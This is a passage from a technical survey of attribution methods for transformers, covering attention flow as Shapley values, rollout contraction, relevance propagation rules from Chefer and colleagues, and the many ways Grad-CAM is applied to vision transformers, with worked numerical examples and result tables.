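In 2021, attention flow gained a theoretical argument in its favour. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, connected it with a concept from game theory. Suppose several players earn a payoff together, and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ could earn on its own. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, over all $n!$ orders in which the players could arrive:

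$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_R^i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R^i)\big]$$

Here $P_R^i$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $R$. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole payoff that satisfies three conditions: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always change it equally get equal shares, and a player's share in a sum of games is the sum of its shares in each game. In attribution, the players are tokens.

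Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in the trivial case where every token receives the same attention. Shapley values must sum to the payoff, so if attention weights were Shapley values, the payoff would have to be the total attention that the tokens give out. Every token gives out exactly 1, so it adds 1 to any group it joins and has a Shapley value of 1, however much attention it receives. They extend the argument to rollout, and show that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values in nearly all cases either, because they measure only what a token adds when it joins last.

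They argue that attention flow does qualify as a Shapley value if all the players come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They compute the maximum flow once, so removing a player removes only the flow through it. Each player therefore adds the same amount to every group, and that amount is its Shapley value. They concede that total flow is an unusual payoff and that it reflects the model's confidence, not whether the prediction is correct.

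The weak point is computing the flow only once, because the maximum flow may not be unique. In the two-token example, the maximum flow between token 1 in the top layer and both inputs together is 1, but it can be routed in many ways. One routing sends 0.95 to input 1 and 0.05 to input 2, while another sends 0.65 and 0.35. On Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's definition, either pair would be the Shapley values, depending on which solution the algorithm returned. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, identified this problem and found that it is common in practice. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* had already raised a related objection, that the construction may give unequal shares to two tokens in equal positions.

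One could instead recompute the maximum flow for every group of inputs. This flow is 0.95 for input 1 alone, 0.35 for input 2 alone, and 1 for both together. Averaging the flow each input adds over the two possible orders gives Shapley values of 0.8 for input 1 and 0.2 for input 2, which differ from their attention flow scores of 0.95 and 0.35. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* avoids the conflict by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its inputs' separate maximum flows. Each input's flow is then its Shapley value by construction, a correspondence the paper itself describes as trivial.

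Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the solution unique by adding a small penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as the flow in any pipe approaches its bounds. The solution is unique because the penalty is strictly convex, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. They also let the capacities depend on the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, or on the product of weight and gradient, and keep only the positive part. One variant outperformed the other methods they tested in most of their evaluations of text classification. The guarantee applies only to flow through a graph built from attention weights, so it does not make up for the parts of the model that the graph omits.

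### What happens to rollout in deep models

A different line of analysis asks what repeated multiplication does to the rollout matrix. Each factor $A$ has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, and so does any product of such factors. Mathematicians have studied these products for decades because they describe random processes that move between states. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, apply that theory to rollout. Their main tool is the Dobrushin coefficient, half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows $p_i$ and $p_k$ of a matrix $P$:

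$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\,\lVert p_i - p_k\rVert_1$$

The coefficient is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely separate inputs and 0 if all tokens draw on the inputs in the same proportions. The coefficient of a matrix product is never larger than the product of the matrices' coefficients. In the two-token example, $A_1$ and $A_2$ both have a coefficient of 0.7. The rollout matrix has rows (0.725, 0.275) and (0.235, 0.765) and a coefficient of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Ten more layers like these would reduce the coefficient to 0.014.

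At that point the rows of the rollout matrix are nearly identical, so the heatmap for [CLS] is almost the same as the heatmap for any patch and mostly shows which inputs receive the most attention overall. Biccari and colleagues prove that a rollout matrix with a small coefficient is close to one in which every row equals the average row.

Biccari and colleagues measured the effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token for each variable. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11, and 0.0000015 with 20, while the models predicted about equally well at every depth. The common row was not uniform, and it differed between trained and untrained models, so it reflects something about training. But it was a poor guide to the predictions. On average, between half and about three quarters of rollout's top six variables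 were also in the top six of a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, but across all 72 variables the two rankings had a correlation close to zero. They therefore present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution.

The residual connection slows this contraction because it keeps part of each token separate. Biccari and colleagues show that $\kappa(\tfrac12(I+W)) \le \tfrac12(1+\kappa(W))$ for every layer. Rola (2026) shows in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that the two sides are equal exactly when, in some pair of tokens whose attention differs most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Both layers of the two-token example meet this condition, so their coefficients are $\tfrac12(1 + 0.4) = 0.7$.

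Randomly generated attention matrices meet the condition only 24 to 30% of the time. Among image patches in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, it held for 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. It held for 64% in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer trained with labels, and for 11 to 44% in models for tabular data. Rola does not know why these rates differ. Even in DINOv2, the bound is of little use for the whole rollout. It was five to thirty times too large, mainly because the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients.

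Rola's measurements also test how well rollout describes a model. In DINOv2-L, the largest of the three sizes Rola tested, with 24 layers, the rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. With a coefficient that low, every patch would end up with nearly the same content if attention alone determined it. But the model's patch features can be used to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel, so something rollout leaves out must keep the patches distinct. The candidates are the value matrices, the MLPs, the normalisation and the residual connections, whose strength DINOv2 learns separately for each channel instead of fixing it at one half.

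## Relevance propagation through the whole transformer, 2017 to 2021

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) could account for the parts of a transformer that attention rollout leaves out, and it starts from whichever class the user picks. But to use it on attention models, researchers first had to decide how to divide relevance where the network multiplies two computed numbers. The first attempts came from machine translation.

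### Translation models and the ranking of heads

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, studied a recurrent model that translates Chinese into English one word at a time. The model's attention weights only link each English word to the source words. Ding and colleagues wanted to measure how much each source word, and each English word already written, contributed to any hidden state.

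They start with the value of a hidden unit and pass it backward. At a linear layer, they use the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$, and they skip activation functions. The recurrent network also contains gates, which multiply one computed number by another. For a product $v = u_1 u_2$, they give the first factor the share

$$\frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

and the second factor the rest. Take an attention weight of 0.88 that multiplies a value of 5. Under this rule the weight would receive 15% of the relevance and the value 85%. The rule conserves the total, but the split depends on the scale of the numbers. If someone multiplied the value by 10 and divided the next matrix by 10, the model's output would not change, yet the weight's share would fall below 2%. Ding and colleagues offer no derivation for the rule.

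Ding and colleagues' evidence consists of individual translations. In one, the model left out "zhong", which referred to the lower house of parliament, although attention had correctly pointed to it. Judging by the relevance scores, the end-of-sentence token and the English word "senate" had dominated the next step. In another, leaving out "bu" ("not") reversed the meaning of the sentence, even though attention and relevance both ranked "bu" as the most relevant word. The researchers suspect that the English words already written, "will talk", determined what came next. The examples show how someone might use LRP to diagnose errors, but the researchers did not check the scores by removing words.

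To find out which attention heads matter, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied these rules to transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French. They started from the score of the model's top choice for the next word, propagated it back to a chosen encoder layer and added up the relevance of the units in each head. They normalised these sums over the heads in the layer, then averaged them over many sentences. They did not continue back to the input because they needed scores for heads, not words.

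In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest, and many of these had a recognisable function. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, and syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its subject. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in a sentence. LRP ranked it as the most important head in that layer, but a ranking by how sharply each head focuses would have missed it because it spread its attention widely.

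As a check, Voita and colleagues added a gate to each head and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15. The heads with recognisable functions were removed last. This supports the LRP ranking only indirectly, because it compares kinds of head rather than comparing each head's relevance with the damage from removing that head.

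### Rules for every operation in the block

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, set out to propagate relevance through all the blocks of a transformer and produce a heatmap. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Its starting point is a general formula for a layer with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $L_i$:

$$R_j = \sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

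For a linear layer without a bias, this is again the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$. Chefer and colleagues wanted a rule that gives no negative shares, as the $z^+$ rule does, but that also works when activations are negative. They therefore keep every term whose product $x_j w_{ji}$ is zero or positive and drop the others:

$$R_j = \sum_{i:\,x_j w_{ji} \ge 0} \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j':\,x_{j'} w_{j'i} \ge 0} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

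Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and −1 and weights 3 and −2, so the contributions are 6 and 2, both positive. If the unit has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1. The $z^+$ rule would give all 4 to the first input, because it ignores negative inputs and negative weights even when their product is positive. The new rule also avoids denominators in which large terms cancel. However, Chefer and colleagues change the formula without deriving it from a new root point, so the justification from deep Taylor decomposition does not automatically carry over.

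The residual connection and the multiplication of attention weights by values need additional handling because both inputs to each operation come from the data. Chefer and colleagues prove that the general formula conserves relevance for addition but not for multiplication.

For a sum $u + v$, the two parts receive the fractions $\frac{u}{u+v}$ and $\frac{v}{u+v}$ of the relevance, which add up to 1. For a product $uv$, the derivative with respect to $u$ is $v$, so $u$ receives the fraction $\frac{uv}{uv} = 1$, and by the same calculation so does $v$. In the example of $0.88 \times 5 = 4.4$, a relevance of 4.4 becomes 4.4 for the attention weight and 4.4 for the value, or 8.8 in total. The proof shows that the doubling also holds for whole matrices.

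Addition has a different problem, since it can make individual relevance scores much larger while keeping their total correct. Suppose the two parts of a residual connection are 100 and −99. They sum to 1, so if the output's relevance is also 1, the parts receive relevance scores of 100 and −99. A vision transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual connections, so the scores can quickly become very large.

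Chefer and colleagues solve both problems with one normalisation. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives from above, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the general formula gives to the two inputs. Each relevance score in $u$ becomes

$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}$$

with the corresponding formula for $v$. The new totals add up to $S$, and neither can be below zero or above $S$ when $S$ is positive. In the residual connection, the two parts now receive $\frac{100}{199} \approx 0.503$ and $\frac{99}{199} \approx 0.497$.

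The normalisation keeps the numbers small, but it loses the sign. The part with value −99 reduced the output from 100 to 1, yet it receives almost the same positive relevance as the part that raised the output. Signs can also reverse within a part. Suppose the −99 was the sum of two scores, −100 and 1. The normalisation divides both by −199, which turns −100 into about 0.503 and 1 into about −0.005. Each unit then appears to have had the opposite effect on the output.

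For a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ are equal, so each factor receives half of the relevance. In the example, the attention weight and the value would each get 2.2. Under Ding and colleagues' rule, the attention weight would get 0.66 and the value 3.74. Both divisions conserve the total, so conservation cannot be used to choose between them, as Montavon and colleagues had already noted for images.

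Chefer and colleagues give no separate rule for the softmax or LayerNorm. In 2022, *XAI for Transformers* traced unreliable explanations mainly to LayerNorm and the attention heads. In 2024, *AttnLRP* called earlier work on transformers "partial solutions".

### From relevance to a heatmap

The final heatmap is not the relevance that reaches the patches. Instead, Chefer and colleagues collect the relevance of the attention matrix in each block, $R^{(b)}$, and multiply it entry by entry ($\odot$) by the gradient of the class score with respect to the same matrix, $\nabla A^{(b)}$. They keep the positive part, average over the heads (written $\mathbb{E}_h$) and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

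$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+$$

They then multiply the matrices of all the blocks, as in rollout, and use the row for [CLS]:

$$C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

Block 1 is the one closest to the output.

Suppose the model has two heads, and in both of them the link from [CLS] to a patch on the cat's ear has a relevance of 0.5. For "tiger cat", the gradient is 0.6 in one head and −0.4 in the other. Multiplying relevance by gradient gives 0.3 and −0.2. The method replaces −0.2 with zero and then averages, so the link gets 0.15. The gradients for "boxer" would be different, so the method would produce a different map.

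After Chefer and colleagues' method multiplies the relevance by gradients, removes the negative part and multiplies the results from the blocks together, the patch scores no longer add up to the class score or to any other fixed total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, credits relevance propagation for transformers with conservation at each layer. In this method, that can apply only to the relevance collected during propagation, before these steps.

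The product of gradient and relevance is also positive when both are negative, so a link can wrongly stay on the map as evidence for the class. In a network where relevance exactly equals Gradient × Input, this would happen at every link with a negative gradient, because the product would be $A \odot (\nabla A)^2$. Chefer and colleagues' rules differ from Gradient × Input and mostly keep relevance positive, so the problem should be less common in their method, but they do not report how often it occurs.

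### Results on images and film reviews

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. In perturbation tests on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they masked 10% to 90% of each image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They ran both the usual deletion test and a reversed version that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, where accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

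They also compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 images. The measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
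| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues, full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Full method, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Full method, one block near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
| Full method, attention in place of gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |

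The Grad-CAM baseline uses the attention maps of the last block, which is one of several ways to apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. Partial LRP follows Voita and colleagues. It uses the relevance of the last attention matrix and propagates it no further.

The older rules failed badly when LRP carried relevance down to the pixels. The area was 41.94 when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first and 43.49 when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. The order made almost no difference, so the scores contained very little information about which pixels the model needed. Partial LRP did much better with just one block, so sending relevance through the rest of the network evidently made the scores worse until Chefer and colleagues changed the rules.

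The full method scored best on all three measures, with its clearest lead on the outlines. Its advantage over rollout was small when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, at 54.16 against 53.10.

Chefer and colleagues also repeated the perturbation tests with maps for the correct class instead of the class the model predicted. The areas for their method improved from 17.03 to 16.04 and from 54.16 to 55.04. Those for partial LRP did not change to two decimal places, which suggests that its maps are hardly class-specific. The differences are small partly because the correct and predicted classes are the same whenever the model is right. In photographs of two animals, such as an elephant and a zebra, only Grad-CAM and the new method gave clearly different maps for each animal, and the researchers found the Grad-CAM maps unconvincing.

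For text, they used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared the highest-scoring tokens with passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. Their method agreed best with the marked passages, whether they took the top 10 tokens or the top 80. They note that people tended to mark entire sentences, which favours a method like partial LRP that highlights both positive and negative words in the same sentence. This test is therefore better evidence of agreement with readers than of what BERT used.

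### How much the last block contributes

The three variants at the bottom of the table test which parts of the method matter. One uses only the last block, so there is no multiplication across layers, and relevance travels back only through the classifier and the later part of that block. It still scored 59.93 on the outlines and 18.01 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

The last block alone achieved half of the full method's improvement over partial LRP, which uses the same block, on the outlines and 62% of it on the perturbation test. Measured against raw attention from that block, it achieved about 87% and 86% of the improvement. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. Going back through all the blocks helped, but much less than one might expect, given that this was the method's main theoretical difficulty.

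Using only the single block near the input gave a much lower mIoU of 39.06. Replacing the gradient with the attention weight in every block reduced the mIoU from 61.95 to 59.88, about the same loss as discarding every block but the last.

### Models with more than one kind of input

Later in 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended their approach to models in which one set of tokens attends to another, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. One such model is LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures and processes the words of the question and the regions of the picture in separate streams. Self-attention mixes tokens within each stream. Cross-attention lets each stream draw on the other, taking queries from one and keys and values from the other.

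The new method keeps a table for each kind of interaction. $R^{tt}$ records how much text tokens depend on text tokens, $R^{ti}$ how much text tokens depend on image regions, and so on. At the start, each token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ are identity matrices and the mixed tables contain zeros. The method then goes forward through the attention layers and updates the tables. For each layer, it computes a weighted attention matrix:

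$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big)$$

This formula is the same as the earlier one, except that the attention weights $A$ replace their relevance $R$. Attention weights are never negative, so each product takes the sign of the gradient, and a negative gradient and a negative relevance can no longer multiply to give a positive.

Let $q$ stand for the tokens that ask and $k$ for the other set. After a self-attention layer on the $q$ tokens, the updates are

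$$R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar A R^{qq}, \qquad R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar A R^{qk}$$

The first update multiplies the old table by $I + \bar A$, exactly as rollout would with these weights. The second is needed because text tokens that have already taken in parts of the picture pass this information on when they mix. After a cross-attention layer, the updates are

$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + (\bar R^{qq})^\top \bar A\,\bar R^{kk}, \qquad R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar A R^{kq}$$

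Here $\bar R^{qq}$ and $\bar R^{kk}$ account for earlier mixing within each set. The second update accounts for text information that entered the image stream earlier and now returns to the text stream.

The bars on $\bar R$ mark a normalisation. Gradients are usually small, so the mixing recorded in a table would have little weight next to the 1s on its diagonal. The method therefore subtracts the identity matrix, rescales each row of the result to sum to 1 and adds the identity matrix back. Suppose the row for one image region is $(1.02, 0.06)$. Subtracting the identity leaves $(0.02, 0.06)$, rescaling gives $(0.25, 0.75)$, and adding the identity back gives $(1.25, 0.75)$. If a word attends only to this region, with a weighted attention of 0.1, the product $\bar A \bar R^{kk}$ gives 0.125 to the region and 0.075 to the other region that the first had drawn on. Without the normalisation,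 the second score would have been 0.006. Giving a token's own content and the mixed content equal weight is a convention, as is rollout's similar choice of one half for the residual connection.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about pictures with LXMERT and with VisualBERT, which puts words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention. They removed tokens from either the text or the image and left the other intact. They also repeated their earlier test on ViT-Base. The table compares the areas for the CVPR paper's method, which uses LRP, with those for the new method, which does not.

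| Model and input | Highest removed first, with LRP | Highest removed first, new method | Lowest removed first, with LRP | Lowest removed first, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image | 52.75 | 51.10 | 61.46 | 63.24 |
| LXMERT, text | 21.68 | 21.61 | 48.24 | 48.70 |
| VisualBERT, image | 49.39 | 49.90 | 68.19 | 68.40 |
| VisualBERT, text | 33.91 | 31.66 | 49.68 | 52.79 |
| ViT-Base, image | 17.03 | 17.32 | 54.16 | 54.61 |

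The range for images is narrow partly because the models can often answer from the question alone, so accuracy stays well above zero even with every image region removed. The new method did better in all five tests that removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, and in three of the five that removed the highest-scoring tokens first.

The largest gains came on DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs. Its encoder processes the picture, and its decoder has query tokens that can each detect one object through cross-attention. In the table $R^{de}$ ($d$ for decoder, $e$ for encoder), each query's row shows which parts of the picture led to its detection. DETR had learned only to draw boxes, but Chefer and colleagues turned each row into a mask and compared it with the object's outline. The masks' average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for an adapted version of their earlier method, 5.6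 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout.

Some caution is warranted with these figures, because Chefer and colleagues counted a mask as correct if its overlap with the outline was at least 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, and left out small objects. With a stricter threshold, the other methods barely beat chance, and theirs was only two to three times better than chance. The adapted version of the earlier method also used only the last cross-attention map, because the CVPR paper had no rule for cross-attention.

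In the supplement, Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the new method one at a time. On DETR, precision fell to 0.1 when they kept only the newest matrix at each step instead of adding it to the old table. It was 11.7 without the normalisation and 11.5 when they replaced the whole cross-attention rule with a plain sum, $R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar A$. Adding up gradient-weighted attention maps over the decoder's layers therefore accounts for most of the advantage on DETR. On LXMERT's image regions, both simpler versions did slightly better than the full method when the highest-scoring regions were removed first, but worse when the lowest-scoring were removed first.

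*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) is a review of research published between 2020 and early 2024. The reviewers started their citation search from a paper by Chefer and colleagues, which they chose partly for its relevance to the subject. They write that cross-attention layers are still difficult to interpret and that researchers have not thoroughly examined residual connections.

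### Was the theory necessary?

In the comparison on LXMERT's image regions, the new method both drops LRP and tracks cross-attention. To separate the effects of these two changes, Chefer and colleagues put LRP back. The area stayed at 51.10 when the highest-scoring regions were removed first, and fell from 63.24 to 62.41 when the lowest-scoring regions were removed first. On the text, LRP made both results slightly worse. They describe LRP as "unnecessary" even for models with only self-attention, and recommend leaving it out because it requires a custom version of every layer. The new method needs only the attention weights and their gradients, which standard software can supply.

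The two papers together show that the gradient mattered more than the relevance on ViT-Base. Replacing the gradient with attention weights worsened both results, raising the area from 17.03 to 18.23 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and lowering it from 54.16 to 52.88 when the lowest-scoring were removed first. Replacing the relevance with attention weights instead gave 17.32 and 54.61, slightly worse on the first test and slightly better on the second. The method therefore worked about as well without the relevance, the part that required the new rules, the proofs and the normalisation.

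The simplified method is close to older ideas. Its product $\nabla A \odot A$ is Gradient × Input with attention weights as the inputs, and its self-attention update is rollout. Serrano and Smith had already found in 2019 that gradients often ranked attention weights better than the weights themselves did. The method needed little new theory, though it added new bookkeeping for cross-attention.

LRP may still have something to offer transformers. Chefer and colleagues' version replaced signed relevance with positive relevance at several points, divided it equally between the factors of each matrix product and had no separate rules for the softmax or LayerNorm. They used the result only to weight attention matrices. A version with better-founded rules, or one that carried relevance all the way to the input, might have made more difference. The tests may also have been too coarse to detect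 a difference, since the areas for the two methods were often within half a percentage point of each other.

Some researchers still used LRP. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, combined the rules from the CVPR paper with Voita and colleagues' classification of heads. They identified the syntactic and positional heads of a language model, removed the relevance that passed through all the others and normalised what was left. Like Chefer and colleagues, they then multiplied by gradients, kept the positive part and multiplied across the layers. They reported better results than eight other methods on classification and question answering, with improvements of more than 3% to 33% depending on the measure. However, the method assumes that only syntactic and positional heads are important, so it will hide any other head that a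 model relies on.

### Maps with only positive evidence

Both of Chefer and colleagues' methods set negative products to zero in every layer, so their heatmaps show only evidence for the chosen class. In the photograph of the cat and dog, the dog's face may lower the score for "tiger cat" while the carpet has no effect on it, yet both areas can end up with a score near zero on the heatmap. A map with negative values could show the difference, which someone would need to know to explain why a classifier was less confident than expected.

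Dropping negative values can also make the positive ones misleading. Suppose a link from [CLS] to a patch has a product of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another. To first order, the two effects on the class score cancel, but the method removes the −0.3 before averaging and gives the link 0.15. Chefer and colleagues had criticised rollout for this kind of error, because it assigns high relevance where positive and negative contributions should have cancelled. Their own methods use the gradient to identify negative contributions but discard them instead of subtracting them.

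One way around the problem is to make a map for the other class too. For the film reviews, Chefer and colleagues made one map for "positive" and another for "negative". BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two maps showed these pieces as evidence for opposite classes. This works reasonably well with two classes, since evidence against one is evidence for the other. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a patch can lower the score for "tiger cat" without raising the score for any particular alternative, so the user would not know which other map to look at.

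Positive maps have practical advantages. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects less well without its ReLU. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attributions from models of text and images to predict which objects people look at. It discards negative attributions as "generally considered to be unreliable", and reports that this worked better than the alternatives it tried that kept them. But neither an object's outline nor the amount people look at it can have negative values, so a positive map suits both tasks whether or not the model also used evidence against the class.

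## Grad-CAM on vision transformers: one name for many procedures

The Grad-CAM baseline in Chefer and colleagues' tests was one of many ways to apply the method to a vision transformer. Each transformer block contains several tables that fit Grad-CAM's formula, so two researchers can compute different things and both report "Grad-CAM on a ViT".

### From 197 tokens to a 14 × 14 grid

The most direct port uses token features. In ViT-B/16, it drops [CLS], folds the 196 patch tokens of the cat-and-dog photograph into a 14 × 14 grid and treats their 768 features as channels. The model orders its patches row by row, so the 30th patch goes into the third row and second column. If $F_{i,k}$ is feature $k$ of patch $i$ at the chosen layer, the old formula becomes

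$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{i,k}}, \qquad L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha^c_k F_{i,k}\Big)$$

The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and usually rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling hides how strong the evidence was, because scores between 0 and 0.001 produce as vivid a heatmap as scores between 0 and 10.

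Neither equation uses the patches' positions in the grid, so shuffling the patches, applying the formula and putting the scores back in order would give the same heatmap. This is also true of convolutional feature maps, but each of their cells stays tied to one region of the image, whereas attention mixes information across tokens.

The open-source library pytorch-grad-cam leaves the folding to a short function that the user supplies. For ViT-B/16, it amounts to this:

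```python
def reshape_transform(x):               # batch × 197 × 768
    x = x[:, 1:, :]                     # drop [CLS]
    x = x.reshape(len(x), 14, 14, 768)  # fold the patches into a grid
    return x.permute(0, 3, 1, 2)        # put features where channels go
```

The user also chooses the layer and the score to explain. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* gives a separate recipe for each family of models. For example, its vision transformer has 144 patches, so a function arranges them into a 12 × 12 grid.

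### Why the last layer gives a blank map

For VGG-16, the library's documentation, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Pytorch grad cam*, suggests using the last layer of the convolutional part. The equivalent in ViT-B/16 would be the output of block 12, but Grad-CAM fails there. After its attention step, the block processes each token separately, and the classifier then uses only [CLS], so changing a patch token at that stage cannot change the class score. The gradients for all 196 patch tokens are therefore zero, which makes the weights zero and the map blank.

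The documentation therefore suggests using the output of the first LayerNorm in block 12, just before the tokens mix for the last time. A patch can still affect the score from there, because the attention step that follows feeds it into [CLS]. MMPretrain, another image library, uses the same layer in the ViT example on its manual page *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, which warns against using the output of the last attention block. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that using only [CLS] also leaves the other tokens in the last layer untrained.

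The tutorial instead uses the output of the second-to-last block, which in ViT-B/16 would be block 11. Only one LayerNorm separates the two layers, but it can change the map. Suppose two patches have the features (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. The patches score 1.6 and 3.2. LayerNorm, ignoring its learned scale and shift, turns both patches into (1, −1), so with the same weights both would score 0.4. In a real model the weights would change too, since the gradient passes through the LayerNorm.

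An earlier block may work better than either. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tested Grad-CAM at different depths of ViT-B/16 and settled on layer 8. The tutorial generally recommends the latest layer before the classifier. The library can also average the maps from several layers, which its documentation recommends "if you're not sure what layer will perform best".

### Six tables in every block

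Wall and colleagues list six tables in each block that could stand in for the feature maps. For ViT-B/16, which has 12 heads, they are:

| Table | Size | What replaces the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first LayerNorm | 197 × 768 | Features |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 for each head | Heads |
| Head outputs, before the block combines them | 197 × 64 for each head | Features of each head |
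| Output of the second LayerNorm | 197 × 768 | Features |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | Features |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | Features |

The MLP output holds only what the MLP adds to each token, whereas the block output holds everything the token has accumulated. Wall and colleagues describe the output of the first LayerNorm as free of information from other patches because it comes before attention. This is strictly true only in block 1, because attention has already mixed the tokens eleven times before they reach block 12.

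The gradients also differ. In block 5, a patch can affect the class score through that block's attention or through the residual connection to later blocks. The residual connection bypasses the first LayerNorm, so the gradient there covers only the attention route. The gradient at the block output covers every route from that point to the class score.

When using head outputs, one must also decide whether to apply the ReLU before or after adding the heads' scores. If two heads give a patch scores of 3 and −2, the result is 3 if the ReLU is applied before adding and 1 if it is applied after.

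### Which gradients set the weights

Averaging the gradients over the 196 patches is the closest match to the original formula. Bousselham and colleagues include [CLS] in the average. A third option is to take the weights from [CLS] alone and apply them to the patches:

$$\hat\alpha^c_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{\mathrm{CLS},k}}$$

This option avoids the blank map at the output of block 12, because [CLS] has a gradient there. But the patches at that point still cannot affect the score. A bright patch is one whose features resemble those that would raise the "tiger cat" score if they were in [CLS]. The map may help locate cats, but it does not show that a patch influenced the answer.

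The choice of score matters as well. The tutorial notes that people usually take the class score before the softmax, because after the softmax the classes compete. *CLIP is also an Efficient Segmenter* (2023) uses the softmax score instead. Its method applies Grad-CAM to CLIP, a model that scores how well images match texts. If "tiger cat" and "boxer" were the only classes and "tiger cat" had a probability of $p$, the weight of feature $k$ would become

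$$p(1-p)\big(\alpha^{\text{cat}}_k - \alpha^{\text{boxer}}_k\big)$$

A feature that raises both scores equally, such as one that responds to fur, now has no weight. The map therefore shows what favours the cat over the dog rather than all the evidence for "tiger cat".

Wall and colleagues drew many of these variants for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. Six tables, 12 blocks and two ways of setting the weights give 144 combinations, a few of them blank, not counting raw attention maps or different scores. The researchers counted "well over 100" plausible maps. The example shows that the choice of variant can determine whether the heatmap highlights the dog, but one photograph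 is not enough to establish which variant is best or how often they disagree this much.

### Swin and other models without [CLS]

Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, has no [CLS] token. Its classifier averages all the final tokens, which for a 224-pixel image form a 7 × 7 grid. Every one of these tokens therefore affects the score directly, and the last layer no longer gives a blank map.

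The old formula is in fact exact here. Let $F_{i,k}$ be the features after the final LayerNorm, and let $w^c_k$ and $b_c$ be the weights and bias of a linear classifier. The class score is

$$y^c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} F_{i,k}$$

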